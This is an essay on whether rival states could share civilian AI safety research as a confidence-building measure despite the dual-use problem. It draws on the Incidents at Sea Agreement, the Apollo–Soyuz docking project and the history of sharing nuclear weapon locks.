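# Shared civilian AI safety research between rival states: trust-building and the dual-use problem

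## The proposal for shared civilian research, and the objection to it

Shared civilian research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety between rival states is a proposed way to lower the risk of war. Scientists from rivals such as the United States and China would work together to make AI reliable and controllable, and to test whether it is. The work would stay in universities, companies and civilian public bodies. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed it in two short paragraphs of CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), where they also noted the drawback. Knowledge of how to make AI safe has many uses, so a rival could apply it to its weapons.

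### Confidence-building measures

The proposal belongs to an older group of diplomatic tools called confidence-building measures (CBMs), which states use to reduce mistrust and the risk of a war that neither side wants, usually without giving up any weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites a standard UN definition that covers procedures for preventing hostilities and escalation, reducing military tension and building trust. Horowitz and Scharre use the scholar Marie-France Desjardins's four categories of CBMs: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military forces, and limits on how ready those forces may be. In arms control, by contrast, states agree to give up a weapon or some use of it.

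All four kinds of confidence-building measures exist because governments have trouble reading each other's intentions. When a destroyer turns towards a foreign ship, it may be attacking or its captain may be showing off, and the foreign crew has minutes to decide which. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union began to work on this problem directly, and in June 1963 they set up a hotline between their leaders. The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy in 1975, when 35 states agreed in Helsinki to notify each other of major military activities and to let others observe them, both on a voluntary basis.

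The most instructive working example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, predates the term. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and both navies made threatening runs at each other's vessels. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. Neither navy gave up any ships or guns, but crews had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, use accepted signals when manoeuvring close by, and refrain from simulating attacks. Each side also agreed to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, share information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and meet once a year.

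The yearly meeting continued even when relations were at their worst. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, Soviet ships and aircraft began harassing the USS Harlan County, an American landing ship that was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Washington counted eight incidents in little more than two weeks. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing the May review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against a delay because the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and postponing it might let Moscow claim that the agreement needed renegotiating. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow, where its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The delegation declined the usual lavish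 excursions.

According to John Lehman, Navy Secretary under President Reagan, the reviews changed how both sides behaved. In 1983 he said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, it stopped, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. In 1985 he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's agreement and gave no figures. But he was speaking in some of the coldest years of the Cold War, so a general thaw does not explain the drop.

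Similar rules have worked less well between the United States and China. The two defence ministries signed a consultation agreement in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Both contained much of the 1972 text, but dangerous encounters continued. Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, offered several reasons. The two governments disagree about which waters are international. Accusations now spread publicly on social media, whereas the Cold War navies kept theirs private enough for a Soviet admiral to admit a pilot's fault and promise to punish him. Because only the ministries signed, Beijing's central government has felt free to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan.

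That is an American reading, but Chinese officers have shown interest too. In 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, with the 1972 agreement as his model. The channel was open again in late 2026. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two militaries met under the 1998 agreement from 18 to 20 November, after a working group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month.

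### What joint research might add

Horowitz and Scharre considered shared civilian safety research because they were concerned about accidents. Each military fears that the other will field AI first, so each has a reason to cut testing short, which may lead to what they call a "race to the bottom" on safety. Sharing civilian safety research is one of their four ways to reduce that pressure, and the others concern military testing. They describe it as a "low-level" measure, meaning that it would involve no explicit military action. Because interests overlap on safety, more governments might also be willing to join, and scientific cooperation might then help build cooperation on harder issues. They compare it to Apollo–Soyuz, the joint American and Soviet space flight of 1975. They presented the idea as preliminary, for others to examine, and did not recommend it.

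They do not explain exactly how a research project would build trust, but their discussion of related measures, together with the naval record, suggests four ways it could.

Personal contact is the most obvious way for shared research to build trust. Horowitz and Scharre argue for it in their discussion of Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. These experts can speak freely because what they say does not commit their governments. They come to trust one another, and some later take that experience into government posts.

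Joint work also gives each side some knowledge of how the other operates. Software makes military strength harder to judge from outside, because satellites cannot photograph a program. A scientist who has spent a year testing models alongside foreign colleagues knows how seriously those colleagues treat a failure. But their conduct in a civilian laboratory is only weak evidence of how their country's army behaves.

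Rival states benefit from a shared vocabulary. In 2013 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted its first measures on cyber conflict. Under one of them, members would exchange lists of their national terms, with an agreed glossary as the long-term goal. Horowitz and Scharre say the lack of agreed definitions is partly why efforts to set norms in cyberspace have failed. The word "safety" could cause the same trouble if one side used it to mean the reliability of a system and the other to mean control of what the system tells the public.

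A final benefit of shared research is that it would open a channel before a crisis begins. Horowitz and Scharre concede that talks are hardest to start when both sides need them most. In 1980 the Americans could take the Harlan County complaint to Moscow because a meeting was already scheduled. An existing channel can still fail. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Scientists who knew each other would hardly have settled that dispute, but they might have kept talking while it lasted.

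### Why AI differs from a missile

The objection is that shared safety research could help a rival make its weapons more reliable. Commanders have reason to hold back from fielding AI as long as it fails unpredictably. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre described systems that did well in the laboratory and then broke down when conditions changed. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, still describe machine learning as opaque and liable to fail unpredictably. Safety research tries to fix these faults. A method that detects when a model is operating outside the conditions it was trained for is useful whether the model reads X-rays or radar. A rival that learned the method in a civilian project could use it in a weapon.

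This would be a smaller worry with missiles, because experts can list a missile's parts, and two governments could discuss how to prevent accidental launches while keeping guidance and warheads off the agenda. Horowitz and Scharre class AI with computers and the internal combustion engine instead. Its methods are general-purpose knowledge that improves AI systems in many uses at once, including military ones. The more familiar term, dual-use, is a weaker description. In arms control, Boulanin and colleagues explain, it usually means that a technology has both civilian and military uses, as a rocket can lift a satellite or a warhead. A better way of training a neural network has many more possible uses, and nobody can tell from outside a foreign drone whether its software uses that method.

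A developer's intentions also do not determine whether its technology is used for military purposes. The Chinese drone maker DJI has said it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

AI's breadth is also an argument for confidence-building measures. At a panel in March 2021, Horowitz explained his doubts about formal treaties on AI by remarking that "it's not like we had arms control for electricity" (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). Governments cannot ban something so broad, so they try to reduce its risks instead. But when the confidence-building measure is sharing the knowledge itself, that breadth becomes the problem. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the deadlock in talks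 on military AI partly to the technology's dual-use nature, but still recommends confidence-building measures as a way forward.

One of two replies to the objection is that a rival's unsafe AI is also dangerous. A malfunctioning drone in a contested strait could start a war that its owner never wanted, so neighbouring states benefit if the drone is reliable. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this argument at the 2021 panel. She wanted to share work on robust AI with allies and, depending on the specifics, with adversaries. She cited the American locks for nuclear weapons, which she said Washington had given to the Soviet Union. The reply works if the rival uses the improvement to reduce accidents, which benefits both sides, but it may not if the rival uses it to deploy weapons it would otherwise have kept in storage.

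The other reply is that safety and capability can be separated. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) treats them as distinct lines of research, so that states can coordinate on safety and limit access to capabilities. Its example is a language model that knows nuclear physics, a capability, but refuses to explain how to build a bomb, a safety measure. The argument is persuasive for refusals, because an army gains little from a model that declines requests. It is much less persuasive for reliability, the kind of safety that Horowitz and Scharre were mainly worried about, so the two sides are partly discussing different research.

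Horowitz and Scharre devote one sentence to a remedy, suggesting "carefully scoping the shared civilian research", with limits that depend on the kind of cooperation and how much information the participants must exchange. In practice, scoping means choosing the topics, people and depth of the work to limit what a rival can gain. Horowitz and Scharre do not discuss the drawback that a project narrow enough to leak nothing may also build no trust. Long contact and frank talk about methods build trust, but they also transfer tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down.

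### Coordination and collaboration

How much leaks also depends on how closely the two sides work together. In coordination, each side runs its own research on its own machines toward agreed aims, and they compare goals, definitions and perhaps results. In collaboration, they work on the same problem together, often with the same data and code. Coordination mostly reveals what people have chosen to write down. More leaks in collaboration, but it also involves more of the contact that proponents hope will build trust.

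Shoker and colleagues made a similar distinction in their write-up of a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, whose participants came from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They put "communication and coordination" and "cooperation, collaboration, and integration" under separate headings, but warned that many measures fit more than one. They identified seven measures for foundation models, the large general models behind today's chatbots.

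| Measure | What the parties do | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Keep a line open for asking who, or what, caused an escalation | Coordination |
| Incident sharing | Report accidents and near misses | Coordination |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Coordination |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Mark AI-made material so that others can trace it | Coordination |
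| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Exchange tests, and data on requests that a model should refuse | Either, depending on who builds them |
| Table-top exercises | Act out a crisis together | Collaboration |
| Collaborative red teaming | Probe models together for dangerous behaviour | Collaboration |

The seven measures do not include a joint research programme. The closest is a passing remark that baseline methods for testing AI could become a shared effort "among allies and adversaries". The listed measures tend to involve showing a rival something already finished, and Horowitz and Scharre's proposal would require more than that. Shoker and colleagues caution that even a simulation exercise can be hard to organise where trust is low.

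Any case of such cooperation therefore raises five questions: what the two sides shared; what they withheld, and whether withholding it left the project with little value; whether trust grew enough to change how a government acted, beyond the scientists getting along; what leaked, and whether it helped one side more than the other; and what ended the cooperation. The naval record varies considerably on the last question. The killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 review by only six months. American and Russian naval officers were still meeting in Moscow in May 2021, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021). According to the CBS News report *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication*, senior contact between the two armed forces stopped that autumn, and they agreed to restore it only after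 nearly four years of war in Ukraine.

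## The Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz 225 kilometres above the Earth. Over two days the three astronauts and two cosmonauts visited each other's ships and carried out five joint experiments, with live television coverage around the world. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper used this flight as its precedent for shared civilian work on AI safety. Its value as a precedent depends on what the engineers had to tell each other, and on whether their cooperation changed anything outside the space programme.

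### A common docking mechanism

NASA came to the project wary of vague promises. In 1962 it had agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to exchange weather-satellite data and publish a joint study of space medicine, but the data came late and were poorer than expected, and the study took more than a decade. When the two bodies negotiated again in 1971, Soviet officials wanted general terms, but the Americans held out for specific goals because of that experience, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for Congress. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the project, reports that American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had warned the first NASA team to visit Moscow, in October 1970, that the Soviets would talk and then "break our hearts".

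NASA first wanted a Soyuz to visit Skylab, the space station it planned to launch in 1973. *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, by the historian Andrew Jenks (2021), explains why the Soviets refused. In existing docking systems, part of one craft entered the other, so the two sides would have had to redesign their hardware to fit. Soviet engineers feared handing over sensitive details of their designs without getting as much in return. They also thought they would be playing a supporting role to an American station. In January 1971 George Low, NASA's acting head, proposed using Apollo and Soyuz instead, according to RussianSpaceWeb. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, included the flight in an agreement on space cooperation that they signed in Moscow on 24 May 1972.

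The engineers designed a new docking unit that each side could attach to its existing craft. They called it androgynous because either half could play the active role in docking. A ring with guides on one craft latched onto the ring on the other. The mechanism then lined up the two ships and pulled them together, and a second set of latches made a rigid, airtight joint. According to a document at the Ford Library Museum, each nation developed its docking system separately, using a single agreed set of interface specifications. The American unit cushioned the impact with shock absorbers and the Soviet one used gears, according to NASA.

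The docking unit is an example of a narrow interface, a boundary where two systems must match and which two teams can specify in full without describing what lies behind it. The specification had to ensure that the rings and latches fit, but it did not have to cover the rocket, the capsule or the factory.

Cabin air was a harder problem, because Apollo used pure oxygen and Soyuz used a mixture closer to ordinary air. The Americans built a docking module, which Jenks calls "a kind of Switzerland in space", to go between the two ships. A visiting crew could adjust to its hosts' air there.

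### What each side disclosed

To keep the crews safe, the two sides had to disclose much more than the docking unit required. American astronauts would be inside Soyuz, so NASA wanted to know how it flew, how it kept its air breathable and why earlier flights had gone wrong.

The Soviets answered most of these questions, though sometimes slowly. The data they gave the astronauts about Soyuz's controls in November 1973 confused the Americans, and the following June, at the astronauts' request, a Soviet specialist, V. P. Legostayev, explained the controls again at Star City, the cosmonauts' training centre. Soyuz flew largely on automatic systems and commands from the ground, and its crew acted more as monitors than as pilots. In December 1974 two cosmonauts flew Soyuz 16, a full rehearsal of the Soviet half of the mission. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, then gave NASA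 a detailed timeline of the life-support system's operation and the results of each docking test.

The Soviets remained secretive about launches and future plans. They offered NASA five days' notice of Soyuz 16 so that American stations could track it, then added that NASA must keep the information from the press until the flight began. Ezell and Ezell recount that NASA refused those terms and learned of the launch by telephone afterward. Bushuyev also repeatedly put off American questions about joint missions with later spacecraft, saying he lacked the staff to plan them while preparing for the 1975 mission.

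The Americans lent the Soviets an Apollo radio transceiver. A working group scheduled nearly two weeks of training on American radio equipment for Soviet specialists at the Grumman factory in Bethpage, New York. Soviet engineers also saw how NASA planned and managed a large programme. They did not acquire the means to make the radio's components, and neither side had to give the other a working design for its spacecraft.

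### The American objections

Some American critics thought Soyuz was dangerous. In January 1974 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported, based on conversations with astronauts, that Soyuz was in some respects less capable than Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft, which had flown almost 13 years earlier. In August Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Soviet space station, and Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin asked NASA for a complete safety review. Bushuyev told NASA that the flight had tested an automatic docking system that the joint mission would not use. After another Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, he briefed NASA officials in Moscow, and NASA sent Proxmire a summary. Proxmire was not satisfied, and in July he published testimony from Carl Duckett, a deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, who doubted that the Soviets could control the joint flight and a separate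 space-station crew at once. NASA rejected Proxmire's call to postpone the mission, according to Time's *Appointment in Space*.

NASA relied heavily on Soviet accounts of Soviet failures, but it also made some checks of its own. American stations tracked Soyuz 16 so that the two sides could compare their figures. After reviewing the Soyuz design and its flight history, NASA's safety advisory panel in February 1975 rated confidence in the crews' safety "essentially equal" to that for earlier crewed flights in Earth orbit. The docking in July succeeded while the other Soviet crew was still in orbit.

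Critics also argued that a joint engineering project was bound to pass American space technology to the Soviet Union. Christopher Kraft, who directed the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and Thomas Stafford, the American commander, thought the Soviets could have learned only about management and doubted they could apply it. Ezell and Ezell add that Apollo's equipment was already out of date by this mission, its last flight. NASA was replacing the transceiver, and there was no evidence that the Soviets had taken it apart. Kraft also thought NASA had learned much about the Soviet programme that it would not otherwise have found out.

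These were the judgments of people defending their own project. In 1980, however, the Congressional Research Service also found "no evidence to date of any harmful effects" from technology passing to either side. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1985 that experts still disagreed. Some thought the Soviets had gained valuable information on command and control and on managing complex systems. The office also noted that nobody had studied whether the benefits of space cooperation with the Soviets outweighed the danger to security. The lack of evidence of harm is therefore not very reassuring. The engineering argument is stronger, because a rival gains little from obsolete equipment that it cannot manufacture.

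Restricting the project to civilians would have protected very little, because the Soviet military ran most of the country's space programme. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the chief Soviet docking engineer, had begun his career on missile guidance, according to Jenks. The choice of what to build together did limit the leak.

The Soviets' clearest one-sided gain was prestige. Critics complained that the United States had paid for its rival to appear as a technological equal. NASA spent $214.2 million on the mission, not counting about $100 million worth of spare Apollo hardware. *Aviation Week*'s editor thought the money should have gone to another Skylab.

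### Trust between engineers and between governments

The engineers and crews came to trust one another. The astronaut Vance Brand recalled that each side at first saw the other as more or less "monsters", according to *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project*, an online exhibit from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Early meetings were tense, but Jenks, drawing on Soviet memoirs, finds that the Soviet engineers warmed to the Americans' informality and openness. Stafford said that good faith was "the key to something this technically difficult". The trust had limits, and Astronomy's *50 years since the 'Handshake in Space'* (2025) mentions wiretaps alongside the vodka toasts.

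The American and Soviet teams went through years of often tedious meetings. Pete Frank, an American working-group chairman, complained in his notes in July 1972 that translations could not be trusted and that understanding jargon took up much of the time. Ezell and Ezell compare the project with the nuclear arms talks of the same period, which had less clearly defined goals and no deadline. Once both sides had agreed to fly in July 1975, the hardware schedule made it hard for either government to stall.

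Apollo–Soyuz partly answers the worry that a project narrow enough to leak little may also build no trust. Each side built its own docking unit, so they were coordinating more than fully collaborating, but the engineers got to know one another well. The Soviets also became a little more open with outsiders. After Soyuz 16 they held a press conference at Star City, and an American engineer who attended noted that reporters had never before been able to question a Soviet crew directly after a mission.

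The trust did not spread to the two governments. By the winter of 1975–76 Soviet and Cuban involvement in Angola had turned Washington against détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. The governments still renewed the space agreement in May 1977, and NASA and the Soviet Academy began planning a 1981 visit by the new American space shuttle to a Soviet Salyut station. By 1978 a dispute over human rights had strained relations, and the White House was unsure it wanted another high-profile joint mission. The plan faded, and relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In 1982 the United States let the agreement lapse to punish Moscow for martial law in Poland.

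The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that space cooperation had usually followed good relations, and found little evidence that it could produce them. Soviet writers said much the same, and S. V. Petrunin wrote in 1980 that such cooperation "depends on the general state of political relations". In the 1970s the Soviet Union also began a second phase of anti-satellite weapons tests.

Some contacts between scientists survived the end of the agreement. American experiments flew on a Soviet biological satellite in 1983, and the Soviet probes sent to Venus and Halley's Comet carried three American instruments under arrangements with German and Hungarian partners. American scientists who had worked with the Soviets on planetary research said that openness had been improving noticeably when the agreement ended. They had just begun to see inside Soviet laboratories. But by 1984 Soviet officials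 were saying that even exchanges between individual scientists could not continue without an agreement between the governments. France, which had also begun working with the Soviets in space for political reasons, chose not to break off its cooperation in protest and kept the scientific benefits.

In the 1990s NASA fitted its space shuttles with Russian-built docking units of the same androgynous type used in 1975, so that they could dock with the Russian station Mir and later with the International Space Station. The 1975 flight therefore produced technology that was useful once the two governments wanted to cooperate again, but there is little sign that it led them to cooperate sooner.

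### How far the analogy holds

Horowitz and Scharre's comparison best supports the claim that rival engineers can work together for years and come to trust each other, even when many of them have military backgrounds. It is less useful for judging the risk of leaks, because a docking ring is useful mainly for docking and Apollo was about to be retired. AI safety researchers would be more likely to share current methods, which a rival could use immediately.

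Some AI safety work might still have a narrow interface. Two countries could agree on a format for reporting accidents, or on a test that each runs on its own models, without sharing their models, data or code. Research on keeping an AI system reliable in unfamiliar conditions does not allow this separation, because the scientists would be sharing the method itself.

Cooperation on a narrow technical interface can lead to wider disclosure. NASA could specify the docking ring without knowing much about Soyuz, but it had to ask about the spacecraft's controls, air supply and failed flights before putting astronauts aboard. A government that relied on a rival's AI test results would have similar reasons to ask how the rival ran the tests and what went wrong.

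## American nuclear locks and the Soviet Union, Pakistan and Russia

Apollo–Soyuz kept weapons off the agenda, but a decade earlier the United States had tried to make its rival's nuclear weapons safer with the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use. Helen Toner cited these locks at the 2021 panel on AI. They resemble shared AI safety research in the way that most worries critics, because the recipient would build the knowledge directly into its arsenal.

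The United States shared the idea of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, refused to help Pakistan with its locks, and worked with Russia on warhead safety for more than a decade after the Cold War. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the technology itself explains much of this difference in treatment (*Keep your enemies safer*, 2024).

### What the lock does

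In a 1961 memo, Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed a lock with a small decoder deep inside the weapon, connected by cable to a socket on the outside. A switch in the decoder would keep the arming circuits disconnected until someone sent the right code through the socket. To get around the lock, a thief would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together.

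Engineers made the locks harder to defeat over the following decades. The first were three-digit combination locks. The next type took a four-digit code from a portable box that the crew plugged into the weapon. A later type takes twelve digits and disables the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers also wrapped some weapons in a protective skin. Piercing it ruins the weapon, which must then go back to the factory.

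A permissive action link (PAL) controls who can use a weapon but does little to prevent accidents. Designers guard against accidents with other devices, such as switches that close only after a warhead has gone through the acceleration and free fall of a real flight.

The United States first wanted the locks because it had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. Around 1960, a visiting congressional team found some of these weapons on foreign aircraft that were ready to take off, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only American safeguard was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told the team that if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he would shoot him. Agnew, who was with the team, told the sentry to shoot the bomb. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes American officials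 who wanted locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or a "Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), issued on 6 June, President Kennedy committed the government to buying the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. Installing them cost about $23 million. In March 1963, five months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

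### How the idea reached Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis had shown Kennedy how weak his control over his own weapons was. American nuclear missiles in Turkey did not yet have the new locks, so he sent the American commander there orders to destroy them rather than let anyone fire them without his permission. He had no such control over Soviet missiles. If a Soviet officer fired one without orders, Americans would die as in a planned attack, and Washington might respond with full-scale war before anyone discovered the mistake. The United States was therefore safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

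The Americans passed on the idea of the locks informally. Ding traces it first through press articles. Kennedy's order needed extra money from Congress, so the programme would have been hard to keep quiet. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, discussed the locks in a public speech to an arms-control symposium in Michigan. He was interested in steps a country could take to make war less likely without waiting for a treaty, and a lock is a good example. Soviet readers could learn from the speech that the Americans had such a device and thought it worthwhile, and roughly what it did.

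American and Soviet experts could then talk about the locks in person, at a Pugwash conference in 1963 and at a meeting in Chicago. The Pugwash conferences, an early form of Track II dialogue, brought scientists from East and West together for private talks. Thirteen Americans and eleven Soviets attended the 1963 conference, held in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, from 20 to 25 September, shortly after the two governments had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. None of the conference papers has a title about weapon locks, so if the Americans raised the subject, they probably did so in discussion. It would have fit in, since one working group was proposing that each side station officers with the other's troops in Central Europe to guard against surprise attack.

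The concept was what crossed over. To use it, Soviet engineers would still have had to design a lock for their own warheads.

The evidence does not show whether American hints led the Soviet Union to put locks on its nuclear weapons or whether it would have done so anyway. In 1971 Washington went further than hinting and offered Moscow its lock technology. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, later wrote that the Soviets were not interested and relied instead on "people watching people who watched still other people". A former Soviet general, Anatoli Gribkov, implied that they did have technical controls at some point. By the early 1990s the Soviet warheads left in Ukraine depended on electronic locks that Russia controlled. The case is much clearer on Ding's question of why the Americans chose to share.

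A donor also cannot make the recipient use a safety device properly. Even the American armed forces were slow to adopt their own. In 1974 the defence secretary discovered that many short-range nuclear weapons still had no PAL. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range missiles, set the launch codes to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared not having the codes in a war. The Air Force answered that no such code had ever enabled a missile, which does not contradict Blair's account, since nobody launched one.

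### Why complexity matters

Ding's theory starts from how much help a recipient needs to build the safety device. If the device is simple, the recipient's engineers can build it from a short description, and the donor reveals almost nothing about its weapons. Agnew's decoder is one such device.

Complex locks raise two further difficulties. Making a modern lock reliable takes tacit knowledge, so the donor's people would have to work alongside the recipient's. A complex lock is also part of the weapon around it. Fitting one means deciding which circuits to interrupt, how to sense tampering and what should break when someone tampers, and it is hard to discuss these choices without discussing the warhead. Each side risks exposing secrets to the other, and Ding argues that governments accept this risk only if their scientists have already built trust through technical cooperation.

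| | Little earlier technical cooperation | Strong earlier technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple device** | Shared as a concept: Soviet Union, early 1960s | Should be easy to share; none of the four cases is here |
| **Complex device** | Withheld: China in the 1990s; Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Shared: Russia, 1994–2007 |

Ding tested the theory on these four cases, using archives and 20 interviews to trace how American officials reached each decision. This method suits the question better than counting outcomes, because almost any theory can be made to fit four outcomes. The useful evidence is whether officials had the worries that the theory predicts.

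The top left cell of the table is open to some doubt. The think tank RAND has applied the PAL case to China, and its *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) counts earlier contact between experts as an important reason for the Soviet success too. The conference in Dubrovnik was the eleventh in its series, so some of the scientists already knew each other. But talking at conferences is very different from joint work between weapons laboratories, which the Soviet Union and the United States did not have in 1962. The role of earlier contact matters for AI because, if RAND is right, even simple ideas spread more easily between people who already know each other.

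### Pakistan

By the time Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, PALs were much more complicated than the lock McNaughton had described. Washington had good reasons to help secure Pakistan's arsenal. Many American nuclear experts thought it was the most vulnerable in the world to terrorists, and the attacks of September 2001 made that fear more urgent. Pakistan also became an American partner in the war in Afghanistan. Agnew, who had gone on to direct Los Alamos, wanted to share the technology with any nuclear state, even Iran if it became one, because he thought preventing unauthorised use mattered most.

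The United States still withheld the locks, citing legal limits on helping another country with its nuclear weapons. RAND also blames the lack of earlier contact between American and Pakistani experts, which is close to Ding's view. Washington instead spent about $100 million from 2001 on a secret programme that gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for its guards. All of this protects a warhead from outside, so the Americans could provide it without learning or revealing how a warhead works.

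Pakistan also had doubts, because its officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that Washington could use to disable the weapons. They could not have ruled this out without taking apart a device designed to resist being taken apart. This fear grows with the complexity of the device, as Ding's theory would predict, though here the recipient needs to trust the donor rather than the other way round. American officials believe that Pakistan built its own locks from a general idea, which would have avoided the problem.

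### When a lock makes weapons more dangerous

Another argument against helping Pakistan was that better control over launch would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would increase the total danger. American officials feared this, according to RAND. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safety device makes each act safer.

The best-known example is from car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring safer cars had not reduced road deaths overall, because protected drivers drove more dangerously and some of the harm moved to pedestrians. Later research has generally found a smaller effect. For example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's study of American seat-belt laws found little sign that belted drivers became more reckless.

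Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of nuclear weapons, applied similar reasoning to nuclear posture, the way a country stores, spreads out and readies its weapons. A government without locks may keep its warheads under guard and apart from its missiles because it does not trust every officer with a complete weapon. Once it has locks, it can give complete weapons to more units.

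A made-up example shows how a lock could increase the overall danger if it leads an army to keep more weapons ready. The yearly chance of unauthorised use is roughly the number of ready weapons multiplied by the chance for each one. Suppose a lock makes the chance for each weapon ten times smaller, but the army then keeps fifty weapons ready instead of five. The chance of unauthorised use is about the same as before, but there are now ten times as many weapons that could be involved in an accident or fired in a hasty decision during a crisis, neither of which the lock prevents.

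The history of the American locks gives this argument some support. The armed forces resisted PALs for years because they feared malfunctions and a loss of independence. They eventually accepted the locks because they could then spread weapons more widely in a time of tension and still keep control. Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had stopped sending further weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. Wider dispersal has risks, but it may also make an attack less likely, because weapons in many places are harder for an enemy to destroy at once.

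Risk compensation does not fully explain the American decisions, because the Soviet Union could also have used locks to keep its weapons at higher readiness, and the United States still shared the idea with it.

### Russia

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange between the United States and Russia, which Ding dates from 1994 to 2007, is the one case in which Washington shared complex technology with a former enemy. It built on earlier contact between the two countries' weapons scientists, an advantage that Pakistan lacked. The scientists had met in 1988, when each side measured the other's nuclear tests, and their laboratories began to work together directly after the Soviet Union collapsed.

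Under the exchange, the scientists worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear materials and on ways to check that a country was dismantling its warheads. Even after years of contact, they agreed on security rules beforehand and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques, leaving out the designs of particular weapons. The work helped prevent accidents and theft, but the nuclear rivalry outlasted it.

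### Other explanations

The simplest alternative to Ding's theory, that countries help their friends, fits Russia better than the Soviet Union or Pakistan. It fails for the Soviet Union, which received the idea of the locks within months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it fits Pakistan poorly, because the United States refused to help while Pakistan was its partner. In the 1990s, however, Russia was poor, its government was fairly friendly, and Americans worried more about thieves stealing its bombs than about Moscow using them. Those conditions would have favoured sharing even if the scientists had never met.

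The law partly explains the Pakistani case, since Pakistan is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But legal limits have not always stopped Washington from helping. In the early 1970s, the law kept American scientists from handing France their designs, so French scientists described their own work on locks and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The treaty also does not explain why Washington refused China's request for PALs in the 1990s, since China is one of the five.

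A third possibility is that Washington shares more when the danger to itself is greater. The Soviet Union could destroy the United States, so the discipline of Soviet officers mattered to Washington. But a loose Pakistani warhead was also a serious danger, and fear of one peaked in the years when Washington withheld the locks.

Ding's explanation covers all four cases better than any of these does alone, but it has weaknesses. Technical cooperation and good political relations usually come together. The American and Russian laboratories could work together only because the Cold War had ended, so it is hard to tell how much of the later sharing came from the scientists' trust and how much from the politics that had let them meet. The device also became more complex over the decades, so the simple case is early and the complex cases are all late. The United States is the donor in every case,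 so the theory may describe American habits more than those of states in general.

The argument about simple devices is the stronger half because it makes no claim about trust. It relies only on the observation that a government gives away little when it describes an idea the other side can carry out alone.

### A permissive action link for AI

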